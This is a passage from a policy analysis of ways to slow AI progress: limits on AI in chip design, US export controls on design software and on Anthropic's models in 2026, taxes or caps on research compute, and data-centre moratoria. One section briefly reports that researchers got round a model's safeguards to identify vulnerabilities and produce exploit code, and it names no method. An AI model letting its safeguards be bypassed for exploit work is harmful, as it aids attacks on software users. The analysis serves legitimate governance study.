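Scher suggests that the software firms and factories could work with inspectors to restrict design tools to approved organisations doing permitted research. This suits a treaty that bans research on better AI chips, because inspectors only have to check what a company is designing. It works less well for a rule that lets the company design the same chip without using a powerful model. Downing (2026) reports in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* that the platform has seven agents that work alongside customers' own models, so Synopsys might not know where a piece of code came from even on its own platform.

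Some of these companies would also police themselves. OpenAI supplies the model and designs chips, and it will share revenue from GPT-Synopsys with Synopsys. Google, Amazon and Microsoft design AI chips too, and Anthropic confirmed in August that it wants to build its own design team. Anthropic already restricts AI chip design by customers of Fable 5, but that limit does not apply to its own staff. An outside inspector would need access to both the AI companies' and the factories' records.

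Limits are much easier to enforce because so few firms are involved. A government can station inspectors at three software suppliers and the few factories that make leading chips, such as those of TSMC, Samsung and Intel. The US can also regulate the software suppliers, as it did in 2025 with export controls on their products. A designer that lost its software licences and access to factories would find it very hard to produce a leading chip.

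Slow manufacturing also makes a limit on AI chip design easier to enforce. Forethought estimates that factories would need about 12 months to make as many chips of a new design as there are AI chips already. If inspectors discovered a breach three months after production began, they could still stop about three quarters of the first year's output, assuming a steady rate. By contrast, a company can deploy a forbidden algorithm on all its chips in an afternoon.

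The inspectors would first have to discover the breach, though, and the finished chip would rarely help them. For example, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from Google's arithmetic circuit, but the synthesis tools found the same saving, so the final gates could have been identical without AI. Engineers could also have designed OpenAI's smaller multiplier by hand, given enough time. An unusually short project might arouse suspicion, but Jalapeño took nine months, and that speed seems to be due more to good engineers than to AI.

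Proof would have to come from records and people. The law could require designers to keep a history of every file, including any model that changed it, and factories could refuse designs without a signed certificate. Executives would then risk prosecution if they lied. On a large design team, many people could also report a breach. But an engineer who read a model's suggestion on a private computer and typed it in would leave no trace of the model in the company's files.

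### Limiting the chip instead of the tool

A limit on the performance of finished chips would avoid most of these problems. Scher notes that inspectors could infer a chip's performance from its design, or have an independent laboratory take apart a finished chip. They would not need to know who designed it or how. But such a limit would also stop improvements by human engineers.

One compromise would be a limit on chip performance that rises at a set pace each year. If permitted performance grew by 30 per cent a year, it would reach 2.2 times today's level after three years, compared with eight times if there were no limit and AI doubled performance every year. The limit would have no effect if AI turned out to help only a little, which may make it easier to accept than a permanent freeze. A government would still have to choose the pace, and companies would lobby over it.

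Designers would also look for ways around the measurement. They could make chips just below the limit and connect more of them. To prevent this, the US Commerce Department added a limit on performance relative to chip area to its export rules in 2023. Designers could also make a chip do more useful work at the same nominal speed. Shan and colleagues attribute much of Jalapeño's success to OpenAI designing the hardware and software together, and an official measure that counted only operations per second could miss much of that gain. A company that can't buy faster chips can also buy more of the permitted ones, which shifts the effort to the chip production link.

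A limit on chip performance works better if governments must enforce it against companies that want to cheat. A limit on the use of AI in chip design suits the purpose more closely, because it doesn't restrict progress by human designers, but it depends on honest records. Requiring those records now would be a small burden, and governments could learn from them how much AI contributes before trying to restrict it.

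### What phones, cars, medicine and power grids would lose

A threshold at the level of an H100 would not cover phone chips or most medical devices, which are far slower. The computers in self-driving cars come closer and might need an exemption. The indirect burden could be larger, because companies such as AMD and Nvidia use the same tools, and sometimes the same circuits, in several kinds of chips. AMD has confirmed that OpenAI's models made small improvements to a future general-purpose processor, which the law would not cover. AMD would have to keep its AI chip designers apart from colleagues who use AI freely, or stop using AI for both kinds of chips.

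A rule that covered all chips would cost much more. According to Sequoia, labour accounts for $300 million to $455 million of the cost of an advanced design. If AI could save a quarter of that, a ban would add roughly $75 million to $115 million to the cost of each design. A company that sells billions of dollars' worth of AI chips could afford this, but a small firm planning a specialised chip for hospitals might never start the project. The real saving may be smaller, because Sequoia has invested in Ricursive and has an interest in making chip design look expensive.

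Medical researchers also use AI chips, and a limit on those chips would make simulations and the search for new drugs somewhat slower or more expensive. Energy use could also rise. OpenAI plans to install Jalapeño at gigawatt scale. If AI-assisted design saved 5 per cent of the power for a given amount of work, forgoing it would add 50 megawatts per gigawatt, or about 440 gigawatt-hours a year. Companies short of computing power would probably have used that saving to run more AI, so the effect on total electricity use could be close to zero.

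### Years before a limit takes effect

A limit on AI in chip design would do little to slow AI progress this decade. If a rule started in January 2027, a leading chip begun that month would reach tape-out between mid-2028 and early 2030. Jalapeño seems to need about a year from tape-out to first installation, and filling data centres with new chips takes longer still. The rule would affect projects already under way sooner, but only in their remaining stages.

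The gains from using AI in chip design are also small compared with the growth in the number of chips. Suppose the rule made every new chip 14 per cent less capable. This is a high estimate, because OpenAI's best result with AMD applied only to certain blocks. Frontier companies' compute is growing about 3.5-fold a year, so they would make up the difference in about 44 days. Delaying a whole generation of chips would matter more, but Brockman's estimate for Jalapeño is only weeks.

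Limiting AI in chip design could matter more if AI takes over most of the work. Forethought estimates that better chip technology could eventually increase effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software) about a millionfold before it reaches physical limits. That estimate includes gains from manufacturing research as well as circuit design, so a rule about design alone would cover only part of them. Forethought expects AI to automate this work later than software research, because much of the knowledge passes from experienced engineers to apprentices and never appears in training data, and some ideas need physical experiments.

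A government can therefore wait longer to restrict chip design than to restrict AI research, as long as it monitors how quickly the work is changing. Officials could tell from design records whether AI was saving weeks or years. If the saving suddenly grew, they would still have some months before the new chips made up a large share of the world's computing power.

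## Export controls on chip design software and on AI models

In May 2025 the US government stopped three companies from selling chip design software to China. In June 2026 it used the same legal tool to take two Claude models off the market worldwide. Both orders took effect immediately without a new law, and the government withdrew each within about five weeks. Both were dual-use controls, which restrict exports of goods, software or knowledge with both civilian and military uses.

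### How a dual-use control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of controlled items. Each entry has a number, which exporters use to check whether they must apply to BIS for a licence to ship the item to a particular destination and customer. Since 2022, the list has included software for designing chips that use the newest kind of transistor, called gate-all-around.

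Adding an item to the export control list can take months. BIS can act faster by sending an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. BIS doesn't have to publish the letter, and competitors that don't receive one can keep exporting. Ignoring a letter is the same offence as ignoring the list, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025). Just Security reports that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

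The rules also restrict sharing knowledge within the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that if an engineer in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign colleague, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's home country. This "deemed export" rule does not apply to colleagues who are US citizens or lawful permanent residents. It reaches further into a domestic company than any other part of export law, but it limits only who may see a technology, not how they use it.

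### Design software for China, May to July 2025

In late May 2025 BIS wrote to Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, which together supplied most of China's chip design software. Cadence disclosed that it needed a licence if any party to a sale was in China, or was a Chinese military user anywhere. BIS had normally used such letters to block sales to particular customers, so Kirkland & Ellis considered a letter covering a whole country novel.

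Synopsys received its letter on 29 May and withdrew its financial forecasts (Synopsys, 2025). A day earlier, its managers had told investors they had heard nothing from BIS. According to the Taipei Times (2025), the company told staff in China that it was blocking sales there and halting new orders. Bloomberg Law's *Synopsys Suspends Guidance After US Notice on Export Curbs* (2025) reported that Synopsys shares fell more than 10 per cent in two days.

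*Synopsys (SNPS) Halts Guidance After BIS China Export Notice*, an article on the investor site Insider Monkey, puts China at roughly 12 per cent of Synopsys' annual revenue. The company's accounts for its 2024 financial year put the share nearer 16 per cent. On revenue of about $6.1 billion, that is between $735 million and $980 million a year. The restriction lasted 34 days, so the sales directly at stake were roughly $70 million to $90 million, and some customers probably bought later instead. In September, after the restriction had ended, Synopsys reported weak sales of its ready-made circuit designs and partly blamed the restrictions, which had disrupted new chip projects in China. Its stock fell by more than a third in a day.

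Chinese designers could keep using the software they had already installed, but they could not get updates or support. An advanced chip takes 18 to 36 months to design, so even a complete 34-day stoppage would have lengthened a project by only 3 to 6 per cent. A ban lasting years would do more harm, because factories keep changing their processes and designers need versions of the software that support the changes.

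A trade dispute led to the reversal. In April 2025 China had responded to American tariffs by requiring licences to export seven rare earth metals and the magnets made from them, which carmakers and weapons makers need. Kirkland & Ellis linked the letters to negotiations over these minerals and predicted that the government might retract the letters if relations improved. After talks in London in June, China agreed to approve more rare earth exports, and the US agreed to lift some of its own restrictions. On 2 July BIS told Synopsys (2025) that its restrictions no longer applied.

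BIS had justified the letters by the risk that the software would help China's military. That risk had not changed by July. In October, when China widened its rare earth rules, President Trump threatened controls on "any and all critical software", then dropped the threat about three weeks later as part of another deal. To keep a link cut for years, a government needs a restriction it won't trade away, and China's hold on rare earths makes such a restriction hard to maintain.

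Each such episode also gives Chinese companies a reason to buy from domestic suppliers such as Empyrean. Those suppliers were still well behind in 2023, when Huawei said that it and its Chinese partners had developed design tools for 14-nanometre chips, which were several generations older than the best. Determined buyers can also get American tools illegally. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for selling design software to front companies for a Chinese military university between 2015 and 2021. Even with only three companies to watch, illegal sales can go on for years before anyone is punished.

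### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Older models stayed available.

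The government was concerned about hacking, not faster AI research. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks said the technique made a cyber weapon operable and accused Anthropic of refusing to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

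Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using these provisions to restrict every foreign person.

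It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Export law fits model weights best, because anyone who receives them can run the model, but online customers send prompts and get answers without ever receiving the weights. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to bring some remote use under export law, which suggests its members thought existing law was inadequate.

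Rozenshtein suggests the government has a better argument that a model's answer may itself be controlled technology if it helps someone build a cyber weapon. But Lutnick restricted whole models, not particular kinds of answers. The government could also argue that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by distillation. *Harvard Law Review* compares this with reconstructing source code from a compiled program. Experts can sometimes do that, but the deemed export rule still doesn't cover compiled programs.

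Within a week of the order, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether Commerce had gone through the consultation and public notice that the law requires for emerging technologies. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The government lifted the order a week later, before any court had decided whether access to a model is an export.

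### What Anthropic could still do with its models

The order restricted who could take part in AI research at Anthropic, but not the research itself. American researchers there could legally use Mythos 5 to improve its successor, but colleagues on work visas could not use the model at all. This lasted two weeks, until Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of trusted partners from the rule on Mythos 5.

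A permanent rule of this kind could slow a developer considerably, because American AI companies depend on foreign researchers. Rozenshtein warns that even a narrower control on weights could shut out some of the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Over time, he‍ adds, it would make foreign talent much harder to attract. Some of those researchers would presumably take jobs abroad, which would shift much of the lost talent to foreign developers.

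Taking a model off the market can leave a developer with more compute for research. The chips that would have served Fable 5's customers were available for other work, although Anthropic may have needed them to run its older models. A compute cap instead moves chips from researchers to customers.

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only if there is a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment with serial numbers. This is a strong objection to controls on weights that anyone can already download. It is weaker for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, since Anthropic had cut off access worldwide by midnight, although it could not cut off foreigners alone. With time to prepare, a company could check passports, but Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that business customers would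 also have to trace every internal tool and automated agent that might pass a foreign employee's request to the model.

### What the suspension cost and how it ended

Nobody has published a good estimate of what Anthropic lost from the suspension. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, too short for customers to come to depend on it, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. The newsletter adds that the available revenue figures are too far apart to isolate the effect of such a short suspension. During the ban, the forecasting group FutureSearch lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public by late May 2027 from about 88 to 78 per cent. Anthropic later warned investors in its prospectus that government actions could reduce revenue and disrupt the business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions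 could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

Five Democratic U.S. senators (2026) worried more about trust. They wrote in August that customers who can't predict whether an American model will be available may choose a Chinese one. They noted that the share price of a Chinese AI company under U.S. trade restrictions had roughly doubled after the suspension. Other news could have moved that price, but the concern is reasonable. Foreign customers who switch to Chinese developers help pay for those developers' chips instead of American developers' chips.

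The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick recorded three commitments from Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but raised more false alarms in ordinary coding. Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and provided for no hearing or appeal.

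In the settlement, Anthropic did promise officials earlier access to new models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and compute for testing them. Officials could use this access to measure how well a model does AI research, although the promise did not require them to.

### A request instead of an order

While Anthropic's models were still offline, the government asked OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A source told Axios that officials had intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). On 26 June OpenAI released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company called this a short-term step and said such a process should not become the long-term default.

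OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington while the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The model was available to everyone from 9 July. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after talking to the government.

No export order applied to GPT-5.6. An executive order of 2 June had ruled out compulsory licensing and set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government up to 30 days of early access. A White House official said OpenAI had not needed permission. Spencer Fane considers the scheme coercive in practice, and OpenAI had reason to cooperate because its main competitor had just lost two models in one evening.

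The general release came 13 days after the limited one, almost the same as the 14-day wait that Anthropic later adopted for its own research. But this delay applied to the public and not to OpenAI's researchers, who were free to use the model to develop the next one. The government's request also would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test.

### How one definition caught the wrong people

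A formal entry on the control list would be more predictable than a letter or a private request, but it requires a definition, and a bad one can last for years. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, adopted such a definition in 2013. Its members wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments, so they agreed to control systems and technology connected with "intrusion software". They defined this roughly as software that evades monitoring or defeats a computer's protections to extract data or change how a program runs.

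Security researchers need the same things to find and repair flaws. When BIS proposed rules in 2015 to implement the listing, researchers objected that they might need a licence to explain a vulnerability to a colleague abroad or to a foreign colleague in the same office. Google said it might need thousands of licences. BIS withdrew the proposal, and in 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. The US did not publish a working rule until 2021, eight years after the original agreement.

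A listing for "technology for automated AI research" could fail in the same way. It would also cover safety researchers, many of whom work with colleagues in other countries, and would make that collaboration harder. Yet it would not slow the automation of research at an American company whose staff were all citizens.

### Chipmaking machines and smuggled chips

Export controls suit the chip production link better, because chipmaking machines are large, few companies make them, and buyers need continuing help from the seller. Only ASML sells machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government has never allowed it to ship one to China. The US restricted sales of many other chipmaking tools in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands added their own controls in 2023.

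These controls have slowed China but not stopped it. In 2023 the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing 7-nanometre chips for Huawei with older ASML machines by printing some layers several times, which is slower and wastes more chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine. The machine had not yet made a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for one. Foreign companies may also help develop Chinese substitutes. Weiss Ratings mentions in passing that the controls have led Samsung and SK Hynix to approve Chinese toolmakers for their factories in China.

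Finished chips are easier to smuggle. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That is more than the roughly 100,000 needed to train the largest models, although the smuggled chips went to many buyers. In December 2025, American prosecutors described one network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

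American policy on legal sales has also changed repeatedly. BIS used an "is informed" letter in April 2025 to stop Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion as a result. The government allowed sales again that summer. In December it agreed to let Nvidia sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

Three bills in Congress address different weaknesses in these controls:

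| Bill | What it would do | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| MATCH Act | Press allies to match US limits on chipmaking machines, and extend US controls to their companies if they refuse | Machines that China builds itself |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales | Smuggling |
| Chip Security Act | Require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location | Chips already abroad, and remote use of chips in permitted countries |

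The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by a wide margin in January 2026. Any of the three bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and the same applies to the Remote Access Security Act. That act matters here because a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without importing any.

None of these bills would limit how many chips an American company buys or what it does with them. As long as demand exceeds supply, a chip that Nvidia cannot sell in China goes to another customer, quite possibly one of the leading American companies. Export controls on chips can therefore widen the American lead while hardly reducing the world's total compute. Controls on chipmaking machines may reduce that total somewhat more, unless ASML sells the same machines to factories in Taiwan or Arizona.

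## Limits on reinvesting revenue and building data centres

Chip export limits don't restrict how much an American developer can spend on chips. A government that wanted to slow the revenue link at home could limit how much a company spends on research, or limit the data centres that provide the computing power it pays for. Officials already inspect company accounts and building sites, so either limit could build on existing inspections.

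### What developers earn, spend and raise

Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Mowshowitz reports that it took in another $16.8 billion in the third quarter. By late August, OpenAI had revenue at a rate of more than $40 billion a year. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) calculate in *An update on AI's most important number* that the two companies' combined annual revenue rate had risen from $30 billion to $105 billion since the start of the year.

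Compute is Anthropic's largest expense. It cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, with most of that spent on research and less than a third on serving customers (Downing (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Research compute therefore cost more than $4.5 billion in six months, more than in all of 2025. Revenue grew even faster, so research compute fell from about 91 per cent of revenue in 2025 to possibly as little as 27 per cent in early 2026.

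Investors and lenders pay for whatever revenue doesn't cover. OpenAI had costs of $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to accounts obtained by a journalist and discussed in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic no longer depends on outside money in this way, since it made a small profit in the first half of 2026, excluding share-based pay and some paper losses. It still raised $65 billion in May and about $81 billion from its share sale in November. Mowshowitz counts $141 billion raised before that sale, of which Anthropic still had $131 billion.

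Tully finds $630 billion of compute contracts in Anthropic's prospectus and reports that the company can't cancel 70 per cent of them by value. Forlini (2026) gives a lower total in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, and Mowshowitz gives a higher one, about $800 billion. On Tully's figures, the contracts that Anthropic can't cancel would take up six and a half years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. A limit on research spending would not release Anthropic from these contracts, so the company would have to find other uses for the chips or pay for chips it couldn't use.

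### Why a limit on revenue alone may not bind

A law capping the share of revenue a company can spend on research would not limit spending funded by selling shares, because that money isn't revenue. Under a 20 per cent cap, a company with $60 billion of revenue could spend $12 billion of it on research. If the company wanted to spend $30 billion, it would need another $18 billion, and a share sale the size of Anthropic's would raise four and a half times that amount.

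Anthropic's real figures lead to the same result. A fifth of its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $3.3 billion, at least $1.2 billion less than it spent on research compute. Tully puts its cash and short-term investments at $122 billion after the May round, and about 1 per cent of that would have covered a $1.2 billion shortfall.

Companies can also borrow against revenue they don't yet have. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when it was earning less than $9 billion a year. For the chips, a separate company arranged to borrow $34.5 billion, buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments go to the lenders. Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips are sold, agreed to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic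 stops paying. Most of that $30 billion pays 5.75 per cent interest, while the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's backing pays 8.5 per cent. Developers borrowed a further $15.2 billion to build five data centres for Anthropic, with Google guaranteeing part of the rent.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. A cap on reinvested revenue would therefore constrain a company mainly when investors and lenders had lost confidence in it, and by then it would probably be cutting its research anyway.

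A stricter law could cap total research spending, however it is funded, at 20 per cent of revenue. This would constrain some companies far more than others. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for 2025 and the prospectus for 2026, in millions of dollars.

| Company and period | Revenue | Research compute | 20 per cent of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 16,300 | more than 4,450 | 3,260 |
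| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,500 | 4,100 | 900 |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | 53 | 142 | 11 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 27 | 183 | 5 |

Under an American version of this rule, a start-up with MiniMax's accounts would have to cut its research compute by more than 90 per cent. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, so it could spend $70 billion. The rule would hurt newcomers most and hardly affect Google, one of the leading developers. Lawmakers could count only revenue from AI, but Google uses AI in its search engine, and nobody can say exactly how much of its advertising revenue comes from that.

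### Four ways to limit the link

A cap on all research spending could instead be a fixed sum for each company, whatever its revenue. A tax on research compute would raise the price of research without capping the amount. A limit on data centres would restrict where companies can put their chips, regardless of how they use them.

| Limit | What officials measure | Who checks it now | Ways round it |
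|---|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue spent on research | Research costs paid out of revenue | Company auditors, though not which dollar paid for what | Pay with investors' or lenders' money; inflate revenue |
| All research spending | Research costs from any source | Company auditors, and tax officials in part | Book research as customer service; shift costs to a supplier or a foreign affiliate |
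| Rising tax on research compute | Operations performed for research | No public authority | Call research inference; split the company; use a partner's chips abroad |
| New data centres | Buildings and electrical capacity | Planning authorities and power companies | Stay below the size limit; put new chips in old buildings; build elsewhere |

American companies already have to separate research from other costs. Listed companies report their research spending in audited accounts, and Anthropic's finances are now public in filings such as *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Internal Revenue Service examines claims for the research tax credit, which can cover rented computers as well as wages. Companies must also separate foreign research from domestic research for tax purposes, because they have to spread the deduction for foreign work over 15 years.

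These checks, however, were built to catch companies that overstate their research to save tax, and a company under a cap would want to understate it. Officials could still compare its tax claim with its report to the regulator. If it claimed a tax credit on $10 billion of research but reported only $6 billion to the regulator, one of the figures would be false.

Prices between business partners would be harder to police. Close to half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, which is also a large shareholder. If OpenAI faced a cap on research spending, Microsoft could charge it very little for research compute and make up the difference by charging more for the compute that serves OpenAI's customers. Google could shift costs this way without a partner, because it makes its own chips and its researchers and customers share them.

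A cap set in dollars also loosens as chips improve. Suppose a company's research spending would have bought 3.5 times as much compute after a year, but a law freezes its research budget. If a dollar buys 35 per cent more compute after that year, the company has 39 per cent of the research compute it would have had without the law. By Greenblatt's formula, its software progress would then be about 35 per cent slower than without the law, compared with 43 per cent slower if chips did not improve. The slowdown would be smaller if the company relabelled some research spending as something else.

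Unlike a cap on compute, a spending cap covers wages as well as chips, so a company could respond by replacing researchers with AI wherever AI is cheaper. A badly designed cap might therefore speed up the automation that worried the letter writers in July.

### The rule for health insurers

The United States already regulates how health insurers divide their revenue. Since 2011 the Affordable Care Act has required them to spend at least 80 per cent of premiums, or 85 per cent for plans sold to large employers, on medical care and on improving its quality. Administration and profit have to come out of the rest. Insurers report the figures every year, and an insurer whose three-year average is too low must refund the difference to its customers.

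The government has had little trouble enforcing this rule. Nobody has to prove that an insurer meant to break it, because a formula determines the refund. Insurers refunded about $1.1 billion for the first year and roughly half as much for the second, as they adjusted their prices and costs.

Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2019), in *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance*, compared insurers that had been below the minimum with those already above it. Insurers below it raised their spending on medical claims almost exactly as much as the rule required, by about 7 per cent in the individual market and 2 per cent in the group market, and premiums did not fall. The rule gives insurers little reason to resist higher medical bills, because they can keep more money when claims rise. An insurer at the 80 per cent minimum can charge $125 and keep $25 if claims are $100, and can charge $150 and keep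 $30 if claims rise to $120.

Some insurers found ways to count more of their spending as care. UnitedHealth owns the country's largest health insurer and also owns clinics and pharmacies. When the insurer pays one of those clinics, the payment counts as medical spending, even though the parent company keeps the clinic's profit. Federal examiners also found insurers that paid bonuses to doctors' groups only when the insurers would otherwise have owed refunds. They found office costs counted as quality improvement, too. The government tightened its definitions in 2022, eleven years after the rule began.

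An AI company allowed to spend only 20 per cent of its revenue on research would have a similar incentive to increase that revenue. Each extra dollar of research would require five more dollars of revenue, so the rule would push companies to sell more AI, the link it was meant to slow. A company could also buy $10 billion of computing power and resell it at cost. If its auditors let it book the whole amount as revenue, it could spend another $2 billion on research without having made any profit on the resale.

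Insurers are also easier to audit than AI developers. A hospital bill names a patient and a treatment, and it comes from outside the insurer unless the insurer owns the hospital. AI developers often do research and serve customers on the same chips within the same hour, and only their own records separate the two uses.

### A research tax that rises with use

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, by the blogger felipecalerof, proposes counting computing operations instead of money, which it treats as an unreliable measure. Each company's research compute would have a fixed annual maximum. Below that maximum, the company would pay a tax at a rate that rises with its use, with a threshold high enough to exempt small developers. A separate cap would limit the size of any single training run. Operations used in failed experiments would also count.

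A company that uses $10 billion of research compute would pay no tax on the first $2 billion, 50 per cent on the next $4 billion and 200 per cent on the last $4 billion, for a total tax of $10 billion. More importantly, experiments taxed at 200 per cent would cost three times as much as before, so the company would have a reason to drop any worth less than the higher cost.

It is hard to predict how many experiments a company would drop under such a tax. Anthropic's $131 billion would cover the tax for 13 years even if the company earned nothing. As AI makes research more productive, more experiments become worth the higher price, so the tax slows research less over time unless officials keep raising it. felipecalerof sees some benefit in this, because less unused research capacity builds up under a tax than under a cap. The post recommends the cap for sudden dangers and the tax for harms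 that grow gradually and take time to adjust to.

A tax assessor would have to track who uses chips rather than who owns them. Anthropic's capital spending in the first half of 2026 was $482 million, about a twentieth of its compute bill, because it rents or leases nearly everything. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also separates use from ownership in estimating how much compute five leading developers use for research and for inference. Officials could use outside estimates like these to notice when a company's tax return looked wrong, though the estimates are too rough to calculate what it owes.

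A simple check would be to subtract the compute that serves customers from the company's total. felipecalerof acknowledges that a company could evade this by labelling research as inference, and proposes the cap on training runs partly for that reason, since a huge training run is hard to disguise. A company might also split in two so that each half paid the lower rates. Tax law has long treated companies under common ownership as one for some purposes, but two independent companies that share their research would be harder to treat this way.

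An American company would not necessarily escape the tax by moving the work abroad, because the United States could tax its research compute anywhere in the world, as it already taxes some of the profits of foreign subsidiaries. But a Chinese developer with no American business would pay nothing. felipecalerof, who is unsure whether a slowdown will ever be desirable, thinks a slowdown would need either an international agreement or a wider American lead over China. Even among American companies, a cap on each one limits the leaders first and lets the others catch up.

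### Freezing construction

Nobody has yet introduced a research tax, but New York's legislature passed a 12-month freeze on data centre permits on 4 June 2026 (Dalban (2026), *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*). The freeze covered only large centres and came with measures to protect households (French (2026), *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*). By December the state had a moratorium, but some lawmakers thought it was too weak and wanted Governor Kathy Hochul to sign a bill with much stricter regulations (Dalban (2026), *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*).

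The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, a bill in Congress, would pause the development of AI data centres nationwide. Campaigners want the pause to last until people know more about data centres (Progressive Secretary, *Tell Congress to pass the "Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act"*). The bill had little support in July, when the House energy committee wasn't considering a moratorium (Siegel and Portuondo, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, 2026). In September the House voted overwhelmingly for a milder bill that would make state regulators consider whether data centres should pay for the electricity they use (News From The States, *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck*, 2026).

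Data centres then became a major issue in the midterm elections. Two weeks after the vote, leading House Democrats and some newly elected ones called for a national moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). They would probably have to introduce a new bill in the next Congress, and President Trump, who supports data centres, could veto it.

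State bills on data centres have also shifted away from incentives to build. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) counted almost 400 new bills on data centres in twelve months. About 11 per cent of the bills in the 2026 sessions offered incentives, compared with 32 per cent in Bernard's earlier count. Most proposed state restrictions had failed by June, but towns and county councils were winning fights against particular projects (Collins (2026), *As data center worries grow, here is every US state*). Bernard thinks this local action may have had more effect than the state bills.

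Limits on building data centres would be straightforward to enforce. A large data centre needs a building permit and a grid connection, and it is visible from the road and in satellite images. An inspector can tell whether construction has stopped without examining any software. Companies could build just below the size limit on neighbouring plots, but the power company would notice the combined demand. Replacing old chips with faster ones in an existing building would be harder to prevent, because the work may not need a new permit.

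A single state can't do much to limit data centre building. Lake Mariner, one of the five data centres that developers are building for Anthropic, is in western New York and has about a quarter of the planned capacity. Three of the others are in Texas and Louisiana. Epoch AI notes that spreading the work over several developers and power markets lets Anthropic build faster, and it also protects the company from any one state's freeze. A national freeze would be much harder to avoid, though companies could send chips to Canada, Norway or the Gulf states.

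### What a freeze would cost, and whom

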